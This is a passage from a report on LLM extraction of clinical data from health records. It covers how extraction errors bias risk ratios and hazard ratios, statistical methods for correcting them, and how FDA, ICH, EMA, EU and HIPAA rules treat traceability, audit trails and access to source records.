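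Several of the extraction studies had no links to source evidence to test. Chen and colleagues told their models to answer only "yes" or "no". CIDER's typical output was 63 tokens for seven variables, which leaves little room for quotations. HeLIX includes a step called "Evidence Verification", but its reported accuracy is that of the extracted values.

The Rett syndrome pipeline sends each note that contains a relevant keyword to two LLM agents with different instructions. Each agent answers yes or no and returns evidence spans to support its answer, and the pipeline records a finding only if both answer "yes". Palacios and colleagues say that the evidence spans were "spot-checked but not systematically validated", and they give no results for the spot check.

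Those spans could have shown whether the links help a reviewer catch errors. Clinicians disagreed with 10 of the 102 answers they reviewed for the 17 symptoms and features other than diarrhea, mostly because the model had treated a past problem as a current one. A reviewer could have caught these errors from the links if the cited spans included words such as "history of", but spans containing only the name of the symptom would have made the errors look well supported.

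A team can validate values and links on the same sample. An abstractor first enters the value from the full record, without seeing the pipeline's answer. A second person, who has not read the record, then sees the pipeline's value, the variable's definition and the evidence span, and judges whether the span supports the value. Each linked value falls into one of four groups:

| | The span seems to support the value | The span does not seem to support it |
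|---|---|---|
| **The value is right** | The link works | A reviewer may reject a correct value |
| **The value is wrong** | Checking the link will not reveal the error | Checking the link can reveal the error |

If the abstractor has read the January letter, the invented patient's date of 14 March belongs in the bottom left cell, and 3 March belongs in the bottom right. Suppose 60 of 1,000 linked values are wrong, and 25 of those have spans that seem to support them. Reviewers who opened every link and judged every span perfectly would still catch only 35 of the 60 errors. Values that the pipeline failed to extract would need a separate count.

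Judging evidence spans adds little work to chart abstraction. Abstracting 100 charts at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours, and judging 300 evidence spans from those charts at a minute each would add five hours.

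## How extraction errors change study results

Some errors will remain in a dataset even after reviewers have checked every source link. The fifth premise is that this corrected dataset is fit for its study. Whether it is fit depends more on which patients' data contain errors than on how many errors remain.

### When error rates are the same in both groups

A hypothetical study tests whether one drug causes more liver injury than another. Each drug has 5,000 patients, and the true risks are 4% and 2%, a risk ratio of 2. The pipeline has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity for both drugs.

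| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases the pipeline finds | 180 | 90 |
| Patients it wrongly counts as cases | 96 | 98 |
| Cases in the dataset | 276 | 188 |
| Observed risk | 5.52% | 3.76% |

The observed risk ratio is 1.47, so a drug that doubles the risk appears to raise it by only about half, even though just 224 of the 10,000 values are wrong (97.8% accuracy). False positives cause most of this bias. Nearly all patients are non-cases, so a 2% error rate among them adds about as many false cases to each group as there are real cases in the drug B group.

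Errors are non-differential when sensitivity and specificity are the same in the groups a study compares. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives what such errors do to the difference between two groups:

$$\text{observed difference}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true difference}$$

Here the factor is 0.88, so a true difference of 2 percentage points becomes 1.76. Researchers sometimes call this bias conservative because it makes effects look smaller, but in a study of a drug's harms, it makes the drug look safer than it is.

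Source links can greatly reduce this problem. If reviewers use them to remove all 194 false positives, the observed risks become 3.6% and 1.8%, and the ratio returns to 2. A tenth of the cases are still missing, because a missed value has no link for reviewers to check. The study would therefore report one extra injury for every 56 patients who take drug A instead of drug B, when the true figure is one in 50.

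### When error rates differ between groups

Now suppose that patients on drug A have monthly blood tests at the study hospital, while many patients on drug B get their care elsewhere. The pipeline finds 95% of the cases on drug A but 80% of those on drug B, which is differential error. After reviewers remove the false positives, the dataset has 190 cases for drug A and 80 for drug B, a ratio of 2.38. The ratio before review was 1.61, so removing the false positives turned an underestimate into an overestimate. If the two sensitivities were reversed, the ratio after review would be 1.68, and every remaining case would still have a good link.

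Differential error can also make an effect appear where none exists. If both drugs had a true risk of 2%, the same sensitivities would produce 95 and 80 cases in groups of 5,000 patients, a ratio of 1.19. A statistician would attribute that difference to chance. With 50,000 patients per group, the difference would be statistically significant even though the true risks are equal. LLMs make very large datasets affordable, which reduces random error but not differential error.

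Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, studied 1,026 patients who received immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy tissue. They tested whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease suffered more of these side effects. They had two sets of data on the same patients, one from algorithms that turn codes, test results, drug records and notes into research variables, and one from full chart review. The hazard ratio, which measures how much faster events happen in one group than in another, was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09) with the algorithms' data and 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29) with the reviewed data.

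A doctor who read only the first result might hesitate to give these drugs to patients with autoimmune disease. Independent errors would normally weaken an association, so the errors in the two variables were probably related. The algorithms may have counted the same episode as both an immune side effect and an autoimmune disease, perhaps because the two look alike in the record.

### Dates and combinations of variables

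In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), extracted dates exactly matched the experts' dates in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of information. Allowing a one-month window raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points, because many of the wrong dates were off by a month or less.

Small date errors hardly affect a median survival of two years if they fall in both directions, but errors in one direction shift it because they don't cancel out. A pipeline that records the date of the suspicious scan as the diagnosis date, such as 3 March for the invented patient, overstates each such patient's survival after diagnosis by the time between scan and biopsy. If one group waits longer for biopsies, its survival will be overstated more.

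A date error of even a few days can matter when a study depends on the order of events. Estevez (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, warns that slightly wrong dates can put events out of sequence. For example, a study of the first treatment after metastatic diagnosis would miss a drug the invented patient started in February, because the dataset wrongly dates the diagnosis to March.

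Estevez also points out that small errors in several variables can accumulate. If a study selects patients using five variables, each correct for 97% of patients, and the errors are independent, all five will be correct for only about 86% of patients. The other 14% may be wrongly included, wrongly excluded, or assigned to the wrong group.

### Correcting a rate

A team that knows how often its pipeline is wrong can correct the result without finding the individual errors. The oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen formula from 1978. If $p$ is the share of patients the pipeline counts as cases, the estimated true share is:

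$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For drug A in the first example, this gives:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.0552+0.98-1}{0.90+0.98-1}=\frac{0.0352}{0.88}=0.04$$

The same calculation for drug B gives 0.02, so the ratio is 2 again.

The formula is valid only if sensitivity and specificity in the hand-checked sample also hold for the patients being studied, and if the people who checked the sample were right. If the error rates differ between groups, the team needs separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each group.

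The team has only estimates of those rates. A random sample of 500 patients from the two groups would include about 485 non-cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of roughly 96.8% to 99.2%. The corrected risk ratio is about 4.4 at the low end of that interval and 1.6 at the high end. If the estimate were below 96.2%, the formula would give drug B a negative risk. Sensitivity matters less for the ratio because it cancels out when it is the same in both groups.

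Rare outcomes are the worst case. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, which appear in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, even a specificity of 99% produces about ten false positives for each real case, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The researchers therefore applied the formula only to reports that an initial search had flagged, about 78% of which were real cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula is also unstable for poor classifiers, because its denominator is close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, which makes any error in the numerator five times as large.

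With source links, reviewers can check every positive value, which avoids the specificity problem because no false positives are left to estimate. The team then needs only a random sample of the other charts to estimate the missed cases, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) works out how precise this design is. When the outcome is rare, even a large sample may give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. For example, if reviewers read 500 of the 4,724 charts that the pipeline left out for drug A and find two cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 73% to 99%.

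Tang and colleagues tested the design on an algorithm for breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, with samples of 125 to 175 negative charts for review. In their simulations, concentrating the review on high-risk patients made the estimates more precise when most missed cases were in that group, but helped little when the risk score was weak. The method assumes that chart review is always correct.

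### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses a hand-checked random sample, but does not need sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the pipeline's average is from the reviewers' average in the sample, and subtracts that difference from the pipeline's average for everyone else:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\text{pipeline's rate in unchecked patients}-(\text{pipeline's rate in sample}-\text{reviewers' rate in sample})$$

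Suppose the team checks 500 of the patients on drug A. The pipeline counts 28 of them as cases and the reviewers count 20, so the pipeline's rate is 1.60 percentage points too high. Among the other 4,500 patients, the pipeline's rate is 5.51%. Subtracting 1.60 points gives a corrected estimate of 3.91%.

The team could also ignore the pipeline and use the reviewers' 20 cases in 500, which gives 4%. PPI is useful because it is more precise, though only slightly in this example. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.7 percentage points from the 500 charts alone and ±1.5 with PPI. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the pipeline gets and narrows the interval to ±1.2, about what the team would get by reading 1,000 charts by hand.

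Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. PPI's main assumption is that the checked patients are a random sample of the population the team wants to study. A PPI correction applies only to the hospital where it was estimated, whereas with the Rogan–Gladen formula a team could in principle use sensitivity and specificity from another hospital, if it has good reason to think they are the same at both.

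### Correcting a regression

Most clinical studies do more than compare two rates. They use regression to adjust for age, cancer stage and other differences between patients. Social scientists who label text with LLMs have a method for this called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces each extracted outcome with an adjusted one:

$$\tilde Y=\hat Y+\frac{R}{\pi}(Y-\hat Y)$$

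$\hat Y$ is the pipeline's value and $Y$ is the reviewer's. $R$ is 1 if a reviewer checked the patient and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the patient's chance of being checked.

Suppose the team checks a random tenth of patients, and the pipeline has wrongly returned 1 instead of 0 for ten of them. On average, reviewers will check one of the ten, whose adjusted value becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The other nine keep their wrong value of 1, so the ten adjusted values add up to zero, which is the right total. A value of −9 makes no sense for one patient, but a regression on the adjusted values gives the right answer on average. The method works even if errors are more common in some groups, provided that the team knows each patient's chance of being checked, $\pi$, and the reviewers are right. The adjustment adds random variation, which grows as $\pi$ gets smaller.

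Xie and colleagues extended PPI to survival analysis in which both the outcome and the patient characteristics contain errors. Their method first estimates the hazard ratio from the checked patients alone. It then compares results from the pipeline's values in the checked and unchecked patients, and uses the difference to make the first estimate more precise. The method gives no weight to the pipeline's values if they are uninformative. To test it, Xie and colleagues hid some of the chart-review results for the immunotherapy patients. The corrected estimates were close to those from full chart review, and more precise than estimates from the unhidden charts alone. They caution that confidence intervals may be unreliable when the checked sample is small.

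Researchers who buy a dataset often cannot use these methods, because the company that made it keeps the hand-checked sample. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) proposes a correction that needs only summary figures from the company. For a single yes-or-no characteristic, the key figure is the share of positive values that are right plus the share of negative values that are right, minus 1. If those shares are 85% and 95%, the figure is 0.80. The researcher then divides the logarithm of the observed hazard ratio by 0.80, which corrects a ratio of 1.74 to about 2.

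When a study uses several characteristics, the single figure becomes a matrix, because an error in one variable can be related to the true value of another. Two pipelines can have identical precision, recall and F1 for every variable and still need different corrections. Sondhi therefore argues that companies should publish the matrix and its uncertainty. Neither the usual accuracy scores nor a matching survival curve is enough to show that an adjusted hazard ratio is right.

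The correction is an approximation that works least well for yes-or-no variables. Sondhi tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data. It also assumes that the survival times are correct and that the extraction errors are unrelated to them, so it could not correct the invented patient's survival time, which starts from the wrong date.

### Repeating an analysis with both kinds of data

A more direct test is to run the same analysis on LLM-extracted and human-abstracted data, which is one of the three parts of the VALID framework. Dickerson and colleagues did this for their 100 breast cancer patients. Flatiron has published two much larger comparisons. Ward and colleagues compared survival in prostate cancer, using treatment groups selected from an LLM-derived dataset of 373,524 patients. Mbah, Ho and colleagues, in *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, studied inequalities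 in metastatic breast cancer, with 25,055 patients in the LLM-extracted dataset and 8,530 in the human-abstracted one.

| Study | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Human data | LLM data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, stage 4 vs stages 1–3 | 2.80 (1.57–5.00) | 2.85 (1.38–5.86) and 2.58 (1.25–5.32) |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, hormone receptor-negative vs positive | 1.86 (1.18–2.93) | 1.66 (0.91–3.00) and 1.60 (0.87–2.91) |
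| Ward and colleagues | Median survival, first-line hormone-blocking drugs, months | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) |
| Ward and colleagues | Median survival, second-line PARP inhibitors, months | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) |
| Mbah and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, Black vs White patients | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) |
| Mbah and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, highest vs lowest income | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) |

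The estimates are close enough for many purposes, and none changes direction. But for hormone receptor status, the expert data show a statistically significant difference in survival and the LLM data do not. Errors in receptor status can explain little of this discrepancy, since the best model agreed with the expert on 99% of patients. The LLM data also give wider confidence intervals for both hazard ratios, although the patients are the same, so the two datasets may include different numbers of deaths.

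Dickerson and colleagues also found the same median survival, 78.2 months, in the expert data and both LLM datasets. But fewer than half of the patients had a recorded date of death, and this analysis treated the others as having died at their last visit. Much of the agreement probably comes from using the last visit date, which neither the experts nor the models had to extract. Changing this rule moved the expert median by about three years, so the missing death records affected this study's result far more than the choice between experts and LLMs.

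Ward and colleagues' confidence intervals for hormone-blocking drugs overlap, but if the two datasets were independent, the 0.9-month difference would have an interval of about 0.1 to 1.7 months, which excludes zero. LLMs also selected the patients for the LLM dataset, so the difference may reflect patient selection as well as errors in the patients' data. A shift of this size would largely cancel out in a study that used LLM data for both treatment groups, but not in one that compared patients from an LLM-derived dataset with clinical trial participants.

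A high P value can also occur despite a real difference. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, an LLM extracted survival data from 160 synthetic patient letters, and a log-rank test found no significant difference from the true data (P = 0.99 for overall survival and 0.89 for progression-free survival). The curves did look almost the same, but the log-rank test is meant for two separate groups of patients. When the same patients are in both groups, it detects only large differences.

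### Error rates by patient group

Mbah and colleagues conclude that their results indicate "model fairness". But they compared hazard ratios, which can look similar even when the model makes more errors for some patients. For biomarker testing, which Black patients were less likely to receive than White patients, the hazard ratio was 0.91 in the human data and 0.89 in the LLM data. If the model found 95% of the tests for White patients and 92% for Black patients, a hazard ratio of 0.91 would fall to roughly 0.88, well within the confidence intervals of both datasets.

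Error rates for each group would answer the question directly, and Estevez and colleagues include them in VALID. The few available figures mostly compare records or hospitals rather than groups of people. Dickerson and colleagues found that most of the LLMs were about as accurate on long charts as on short ones, while research coordinators were less accurate on longer charts. Sicker patients tend to have longer charts, so human abstraction can produce differential errors too, and an LLM might reduce them. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* includes a small test on 14 documents from four outside institutions, in which accuracy was 89.5% for drug names and 87.0% for doses, compared with over 90% on internal documents. If that gap is real, a study whose groups attend different hospitals would have differential errors in drug data.

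Measuring such gaps for a rare outcome requires reviewing many charts. A team needs about 72 true cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 95% and 80%. At drug B's risk of 2%, finding that many cases takes about 3,600 randomly chosen charts, or most of the drug B group.

A team that cannot do this can still calculate how large the gap would have to be to explain its result. For the two drugs, the ratio after review was 2.38. If the true risks were equal, the pipeline would have to find 2.38 times as large a share of cases for drug A as for drug B, such as 95% against 40%. Even a modest check would probably detect a gap that wide. But a gap of only 95% against 80% would explain a ratio of 1.19, so a team with that result should read more charts before publishing it.

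## What regulators require of data extracted from health records

Drug companies submit studies of health records to support a new use for a drug already on the market or to answer questions about its safety. A regulator that relies on such a study may also want to read the original records. The main US, European and international rules call for a way to trace data back to those records, evidence that the extraction method is accurate, a log of changes, and access for inspectors. None of them requires companies to link each extracted value to the passage it came from. Such links help with tracing and inspection but cannot replace evidence of accuracy or a log of changes.

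Most of these rules are guidance, not law. Guidance describes how an agency currently thinks a company can meet its legal duties, but the company may meet them another way. In US drug guidance, "should" means recommended. A company that ignores a recommendation doesn't break the law, but it may have trouble persuading the agency to accept its study. Almost none of these rules apply to academic teams that publish their results and submit nothing to a regulator, although privacy law still does.

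### Tracing and validation in US guidance

The most relevant text is *Real-World Data* (2024), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug. It defines reliable data as accurate, complete and traceable.

The formal definition of traceability covers where a piece of data came from and how it reached the health record or insurance claim. Read literally, it includes how the invented patient's biopsy date got into the hospital's record, but not how it got from there into the dataset. In later passages, FDA goes further and recommends data quality reports that cover, where applicable, whether users can track data elements back to their "points of origin", with every modification documented.

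This passage is where FDA comes closest in the guidance to asking for a link from every value to its source. But a point of origin could be a database or a document, and FDA does not mention sentences or character positions. An entry such as "14 March 2024, from pathology report 88213" would arguably be enough without an evidence span.

FDA also recommends checking data against the original source, such as pathology reports and discharge notes. Processing should not change the meaning of the data or lose important context. A pipeline that turns "suspicious for metastasis" into a date of metastatic diagnosis does both, even if it links the date precisely to the source text.

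When AI extracts data from free text, FDA recommends that the study protocol give the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its training, and the validation results. This list suits a small model that a team trains itself, but a team that uses a commercial LLM usually cannot find out what the developer trained it on. The team can report the exact version, the prompt, the documents searched and the accuracy on its own records, and FDA would learn more about the extracted values from these than from the training data.

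The recommendations on validation are much more detailed. FDA recommends two definitions of each important variable. The conceptual definition gives the medical meaning, which for the invented study is the date of tissue confirmation. The operational definition describes how to find that date in the data. For an LLM pipeline, the operational definition would reasonably include the document filter, the prompt and the merging rule, so the company would have to justify a rule such as "earliest date wins".

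If a company cannot verify an outcome for every patient, FDA recommends checking a sample and justifying how it was chosen. Accuracy figures from an earlier study should ideally come from the same data source and similar patients. FDA also warns that positive predictive value (another name for precision) is inadequate by itself when cases and non-cases are both common. Opening the link behind every positive value lets a team calculate only positive predictive value.

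Companies may also need to measure accuracy separately for each treatment group. A validation study split by drug could reveal a gap like the one in the earlier liver-injury example, but source links could not. FDA also recommends quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how much errors of a given size could change the result.

The invented patient's January letter fits one of FDA's categories of missing data. A test result may be missing because nobody ordered the test, nobody carried it out, the result never reached the data source, or the result is there in a form the researchers could not use. FDA wants companies to understand which of these happened. A pipeline that keeps a list of unread scans can at least report how many patients had an unread scan.

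### Audit trails and source records

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Real-World Data and Real-World Evidence* (2023) is also final guidance. It mainly covers non-interventional studies, in which patients received a marketed drug as part of ordinary care. Companies should start an audit trail when they extract the data and maintain it for as long as they keep the dataset. The trail should record who had access, changes to the data and protocol, and the analyses performed. For the invented patient, it would include the reviewer's change from 3 March to 14 March, but it would not have to identify the sentence that justified the change.

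Audit trails also have a basis in law. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require and to those that companies submit under the main US drug laws. Companies must validate the systems that hold these records and log the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete them. A change must not hide the earlier entry, so where Part 11 applies, the date of 3 March has to stay visible after the correction. Part 11 does not require the reviewer to cite any text from the chart.

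FDA has said it does not intend to assess hospitals' own record systems against Part 11, so the audit trail an inspector sees may begin only when the data reach the company.

In its 2013 guidance on electronic source data in clinical trials, FDA recommends that each data element in the electronic case report form carry an identifier showing who or what entered it, when, and for which patient. If software selects values from a health record, FDA treats the record as the source and expects it to be available at inspection. Like a source link, the identifier is attached to each value, but it does not point to a passage in the record.

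The same extracted date can fall under different rules depending on its use. A non-interventional study does not need an investigational new drug application, the filing a company makes before testing a drug in people. But if a company gives a new drug to volunteers and compares them with past patients whose data came from health records, the study is a trial, and FDA generally applies its trial regulations wherever the comparison data came from. A team that builds a dataset for one purpose and later sells it for the other may not have kept the right records.

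### FDA's draft guidance on AI models

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its examples include processing real-world data to assess outcomes, so it would probably cover a pipeline that extracts a study's main outcome. It does not cover software that only makes a company's internal work more efficient, unless the software could affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

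The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The amount of evidence should match the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

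A pipeline that sets the start of every patient's survival time has a lot of influence if nobody else reads the charts. Studies of reviewers only partly support the argument that having a person confirm each value through source links reduces this risk. Reviewers probably catch miscopied dates, but the physicians who used CORA often accepted wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. A company making this argument would have a stronger case if it measured how many errors its own reviewers catch.

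The draft also calls for traceable data, but that passage concerns the data used to develop a model, not the values a model extracts.

FDA appears not to have finalized its January 2025 draft as of December 2026. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications as recent as January 2026, gives only the draft version. Staff changes may have slowed the work. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by July. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who was leading FDA-wide AI efforts. FDA officials have also reported more submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, according to *DIA*, a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

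### International and European rules

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry write common guidelines, revised its clinical trial standard, E6(R3), in 2025. It defines source records as original documents or data, or certified copies of them. Changes to source records should be traceable and not obscure the original entry. How much checking a value needs depends on its importance to the trial. EU law requires trial sponsors to take ICH's trial standards into account, which gives E6(R3) more force there than ordinary guidance.

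E6(R3) applies to trials, while a separate guideline, ICH M14, covers non-interventional studies that use real-world data to assess drug safety. Castor (2026), a company that sells research software, reports that FDA adopted M14 in March 2026 and tells customers they must now specify and document data provenance before submission. FDA adopts ICH guidelines as nonbinding guidance, so "must" is too strong. Because M14 focuses on safety, a study of whether a drug works would still depend mainly on FDA's other documents.

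The European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials, in effect since September 2023, also covers AI tools. It calls for validated systems, audit trails, and data that remain traceable from first capture onward. In a 2024 reflection paper on AI, the EMA adds that EMA assessors may need the development logs and a description of the data processing when a model has a large influence on a regulatory decision. In January 2026, the EMA and FDA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. One calls for documentation that lets others trace and verify the data's sources and processing. The principles are short and general and don't set a format for that documentation.

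The European Health Data Space regulation also affects extraction pipelines. It gives researchers a way to access health data across the EU, and most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. It creates a quality label for datasets, which will be compulsory for datasets collected and processed with public funding. The label covers documentation, completeness, accuracy and how the holder manages quality. Because it describes the dataset as a whole, a dataset could have a good label without any links to source evidence.

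The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university team's own pipeline would probably qualify, but a commercial product that researchers use would not, because the Act's preamble keeps other AI systems in scope even when their users do research. The Act would still impose few requirements on such a product, since extracting data for research is not on its list of high-risk uses. That could change if the same product guided patients' treatment and counted as a medical device. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's logging rules concern events during operation, not evidence for each output.

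| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Closest it comes to a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Binding law | Holders of electronic records under FDA rules | Time-stamped log of changes |
| European Health Data Space | Binding law; most research rules apply from 2029 | Holders and users of health data | Description of a dataset's sources |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, phasing in | Providers and users of AI systems, with a research exemption | Event logs for high-risk systems |
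| FDA, health records and claims | Final guidance | Companies submitting drug studies | Data elements traceable to "points of origin" |
| FDA, real-world data | Final guidance | Companies submitting drug studies, mainly non-interventional | Audit trail from extraction; source data open to inspection |
| FDA, electronic source data | Final guidance | Clinical trials | Identifier on each data element |
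| FDA, AI models | Apparently still a draft | Companies using AI to produce evidence about drugs | Traceable development data |
| ICH E6(R3) | Final guideline; EU trial sponsors must take it into account | Clinical trials | Traceable changes to source records |
| ICH M14 | Final guideline | Drug safety studies using real-world data | Documented provenance |
| EMA, computerised systems | Guideline in effect | Clinical trials | Data traceable from first capture |
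| EMA, AI reflection paper | Final, nonbinding | Drug companies using AI | Description of data processing |
| EMA–FDA principles | Final, nonbinding | Drug developers using AI | Traceable record of sources and processing |

### ALCOA and the invented patient

Many of these documents draw on the ALCOA principles, under which data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Stan Woollen, an FDA official, coined the acronym in the 1990s, when inspectors mostly read paper records. E6(R3) and the EMA's guideline both add "complete", and the EMA's guideline also adds "consistent", "enduring", "available" and "traceable".

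With an LLM pipeline, the principles apply to two things, the hospital's record and the research team's record of what it did with it. The full record for the invented patient, after the reviewer's correction to 14 March, does well on most of them:

| Principle | Meaning | The invented patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Readers can tell who or what produced the data | Yes. The record names the model version behind 3 March and the reviewer behind 14 March |
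| Legible | People can read and understand it | Yes for the linked reports. The January letter is legible to a person, but the pipeline could not read it |
| Contemporaneous | Someone recorded it when it happened | Yes. The laboratory recorded the biopsy at the time, and the software logged the extraction and the correction as they occurred |
| Original | It is the first record or a reliable copy | Partly. The hospital's report is the original, and the quotation is a copy that someone can check against it |
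| Accurate | It is correct | No. The January letter reports an earlier biopsy |
| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | No. The pipeline never read the letter |

The timing rule treats the extraction as a new event with its own time. An LLM that reads a 2024 biopsy report in 2026 is not recording the biopsy late, because the laboratory already recorded it. But if the team reconstructed the extraction log from memory months afterward, the log would fail the rule even if every date in it were right.

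The term "original" is also easy to misapply. A model's answer is an original record of what the model returned, but not a source record of the patient's illness. A quotation from a pathology report does not become the source if the hospital deletes the report and the research team keeps only the quotation. The team would need a certified copy of the report, which someone has verified to have the same information as the original.

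Most of the principles describe good record-keeping, and a wrong value can satisfy them. Only accuracy and completeness fail here.

### Privacy limits on source links

A source link is useful at inspection only if someone can open the original note, and privacy rules often prevent that. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, a hospital can share data more freely after de-identifying them. One method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including any date about the patient more specific than a year. The invented patient's date of metastatic diagnosis would become "2024". The hospital could calculate survival time beforehand and share it in days, but the recipient could not check the calculation.

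Other methods keep more detail. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can share a "limited data set", which may include full dates, under an agreement about its use. Some teams shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the time between events. If the hospital moves the invented patient's dates back by 23 days, 14 March becomes 20 February, and the quotation "Collected: 14 Mar 2024" has to change too. The changed quotation will fail a verbatim check against the original report.

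Evidence spans can compromise patients' privacy because a sentence from a note may contain a name, a hometown or an unusual event. A company that sells data may therefore delete the quotations and keep only the values. Even if the company keeps the quotations, the link may lead only to an identifier, such as note 88213, that no one outside the hospital can look up.

FDA recommends that companies document how they de-identified records and any process for finding the patient in the original data "without losing traceability". One option is a token, a code that replaces the patient's identity. HIPAA allows the hospital to assign such a code and keep the means of reversing it, but not to share them. Only the hospital, not the drug company, can therefore use a code such as 0417 to find the patient's chart.

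| Who | What they can usually open |
|---|---|
| The hospital | The original note, if it kept the code and the right version |
| A data company | The original or a de-identified copy, depending on its contract |
| A drug company that bought the dataset | The value, and perhaps an edited quotation |
| An FDA inspector | The original note, if the law or the drug company's agreements provide access |
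| An outside researcher | The published data, if there are any |

The European Health Data Space will have a similar split. Researchers will work in a secure computing environment with anonymized data or, if their study needs it, pseudonymized data, in which codes replace identities. Only the public body that grants access or a trusted third party will be able to reverse the codes. A source link may still lead to a de-identified note inside the secure environment, but researchers will not be able to follow it to the hospital's original.

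### What FDA will accept without identities

In December 2025, FDA announced in a press release that it would no longer always require identifiable data on individual patients when a medical device submission uses real-world evidence. Reviewers will judge each submission separately. The change, which came in a final guidance dated 17 December, opens the way for large de-identified databases, including the SEER cancer registries (Eglovitch, *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions*, 2025). But FDA kept its detailed recommendations for documenting whether data are fit for purpose (Morgan Lewis, *Awash in Data*, 2026).

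A device company that uses such a registry may be unable to access the notes behind it. The company will depend on the registry's own checks and definitions, which can change. For example, SEER's June 2026 change to how it dates some prostate cancers could move a patient's diagnosis date by more than a year, even if the chart stays the same.

The older policy still applies to drugs. FDA said in the same release only that it "intends to consider" a similar update for them. It has since asked for ideas on how companies could submit patient-level data more effectively, so the question seems to be open (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*). In March 2026, FDA's Marie Bradley was still advising companies to make sure patient-level data are available for review and traceable to the source (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers insights on agency’s criteria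 for RWD in regulatory submissions*).

Patient-level data need not include names. FDA can rerun the survival analysis from a table that has one row per patient and identifies the invented patient only as 0417. But an inspector needs the chart to verify the date 14 March.

### Access at inspection

By law, drug companies must be able to submit patient-level data when FDA's rules on marketing applications (21 CFR 314.50 and 601.2) require it. If someone else owns the data, FDA recommends an agreement with the owner that guarantees the drug company the patient-level data and access to the source records needed to verify them. A drug company that buys a dataset without such an agreement may be unable to get one later, especially if the seller's contracts with hospitals do not allow inspections.

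If the drug company is not allowed to see patient-level data, the data company can send the data directly to FDA, through an early application of its own or a confidential file called a Type V drug master file. The drug company then provides a letter from the data company that authorizes FDA to use the data. In its 2023 guidance, FDA said it would not accept links to external databases in place of the data, so a dataset of working source links would not meet the requirement to submit the data.

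FDA also expects companies to submit enough data and code for the agency to repeat the statistical analysis. This does not require the LLM to reproduce its answers, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, as happened in the Rett syndrome study. Once a model is withdrawn, the stored outputs, prompts and logs are the only evidence of how it produced a value.

Source links could save an inspector a lot of time. With the hospital's cooperation, the inspector could choose 50 values and open the passage behind each one in an afternoon. But an inspector who opened only the invented patient's linked pathology report would approve the wrong date. The inspector would need the whole chart, including scans, to find the January letter, so an access agreement that covers only the linked notes is too narrow.

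## What journals and reporting guidelines require

A university team that publishes its results but submits nothing to a regulator will probably never be inspected. Editors and peer reviewers will read its work, but they usually see only the manuscript and its supplements. Their knowledge of the extraction therefore depends on what the journal requires authors to report.

Authors must follow a journal's own policies to be published there. Reporting checklists, which list what a paper of a given type should contain, bind authors only if the journal requires them. Review articles and editors' associations offer non-binding advice, which includes the clearest call to link every extracted value to its source.

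### Journal policies

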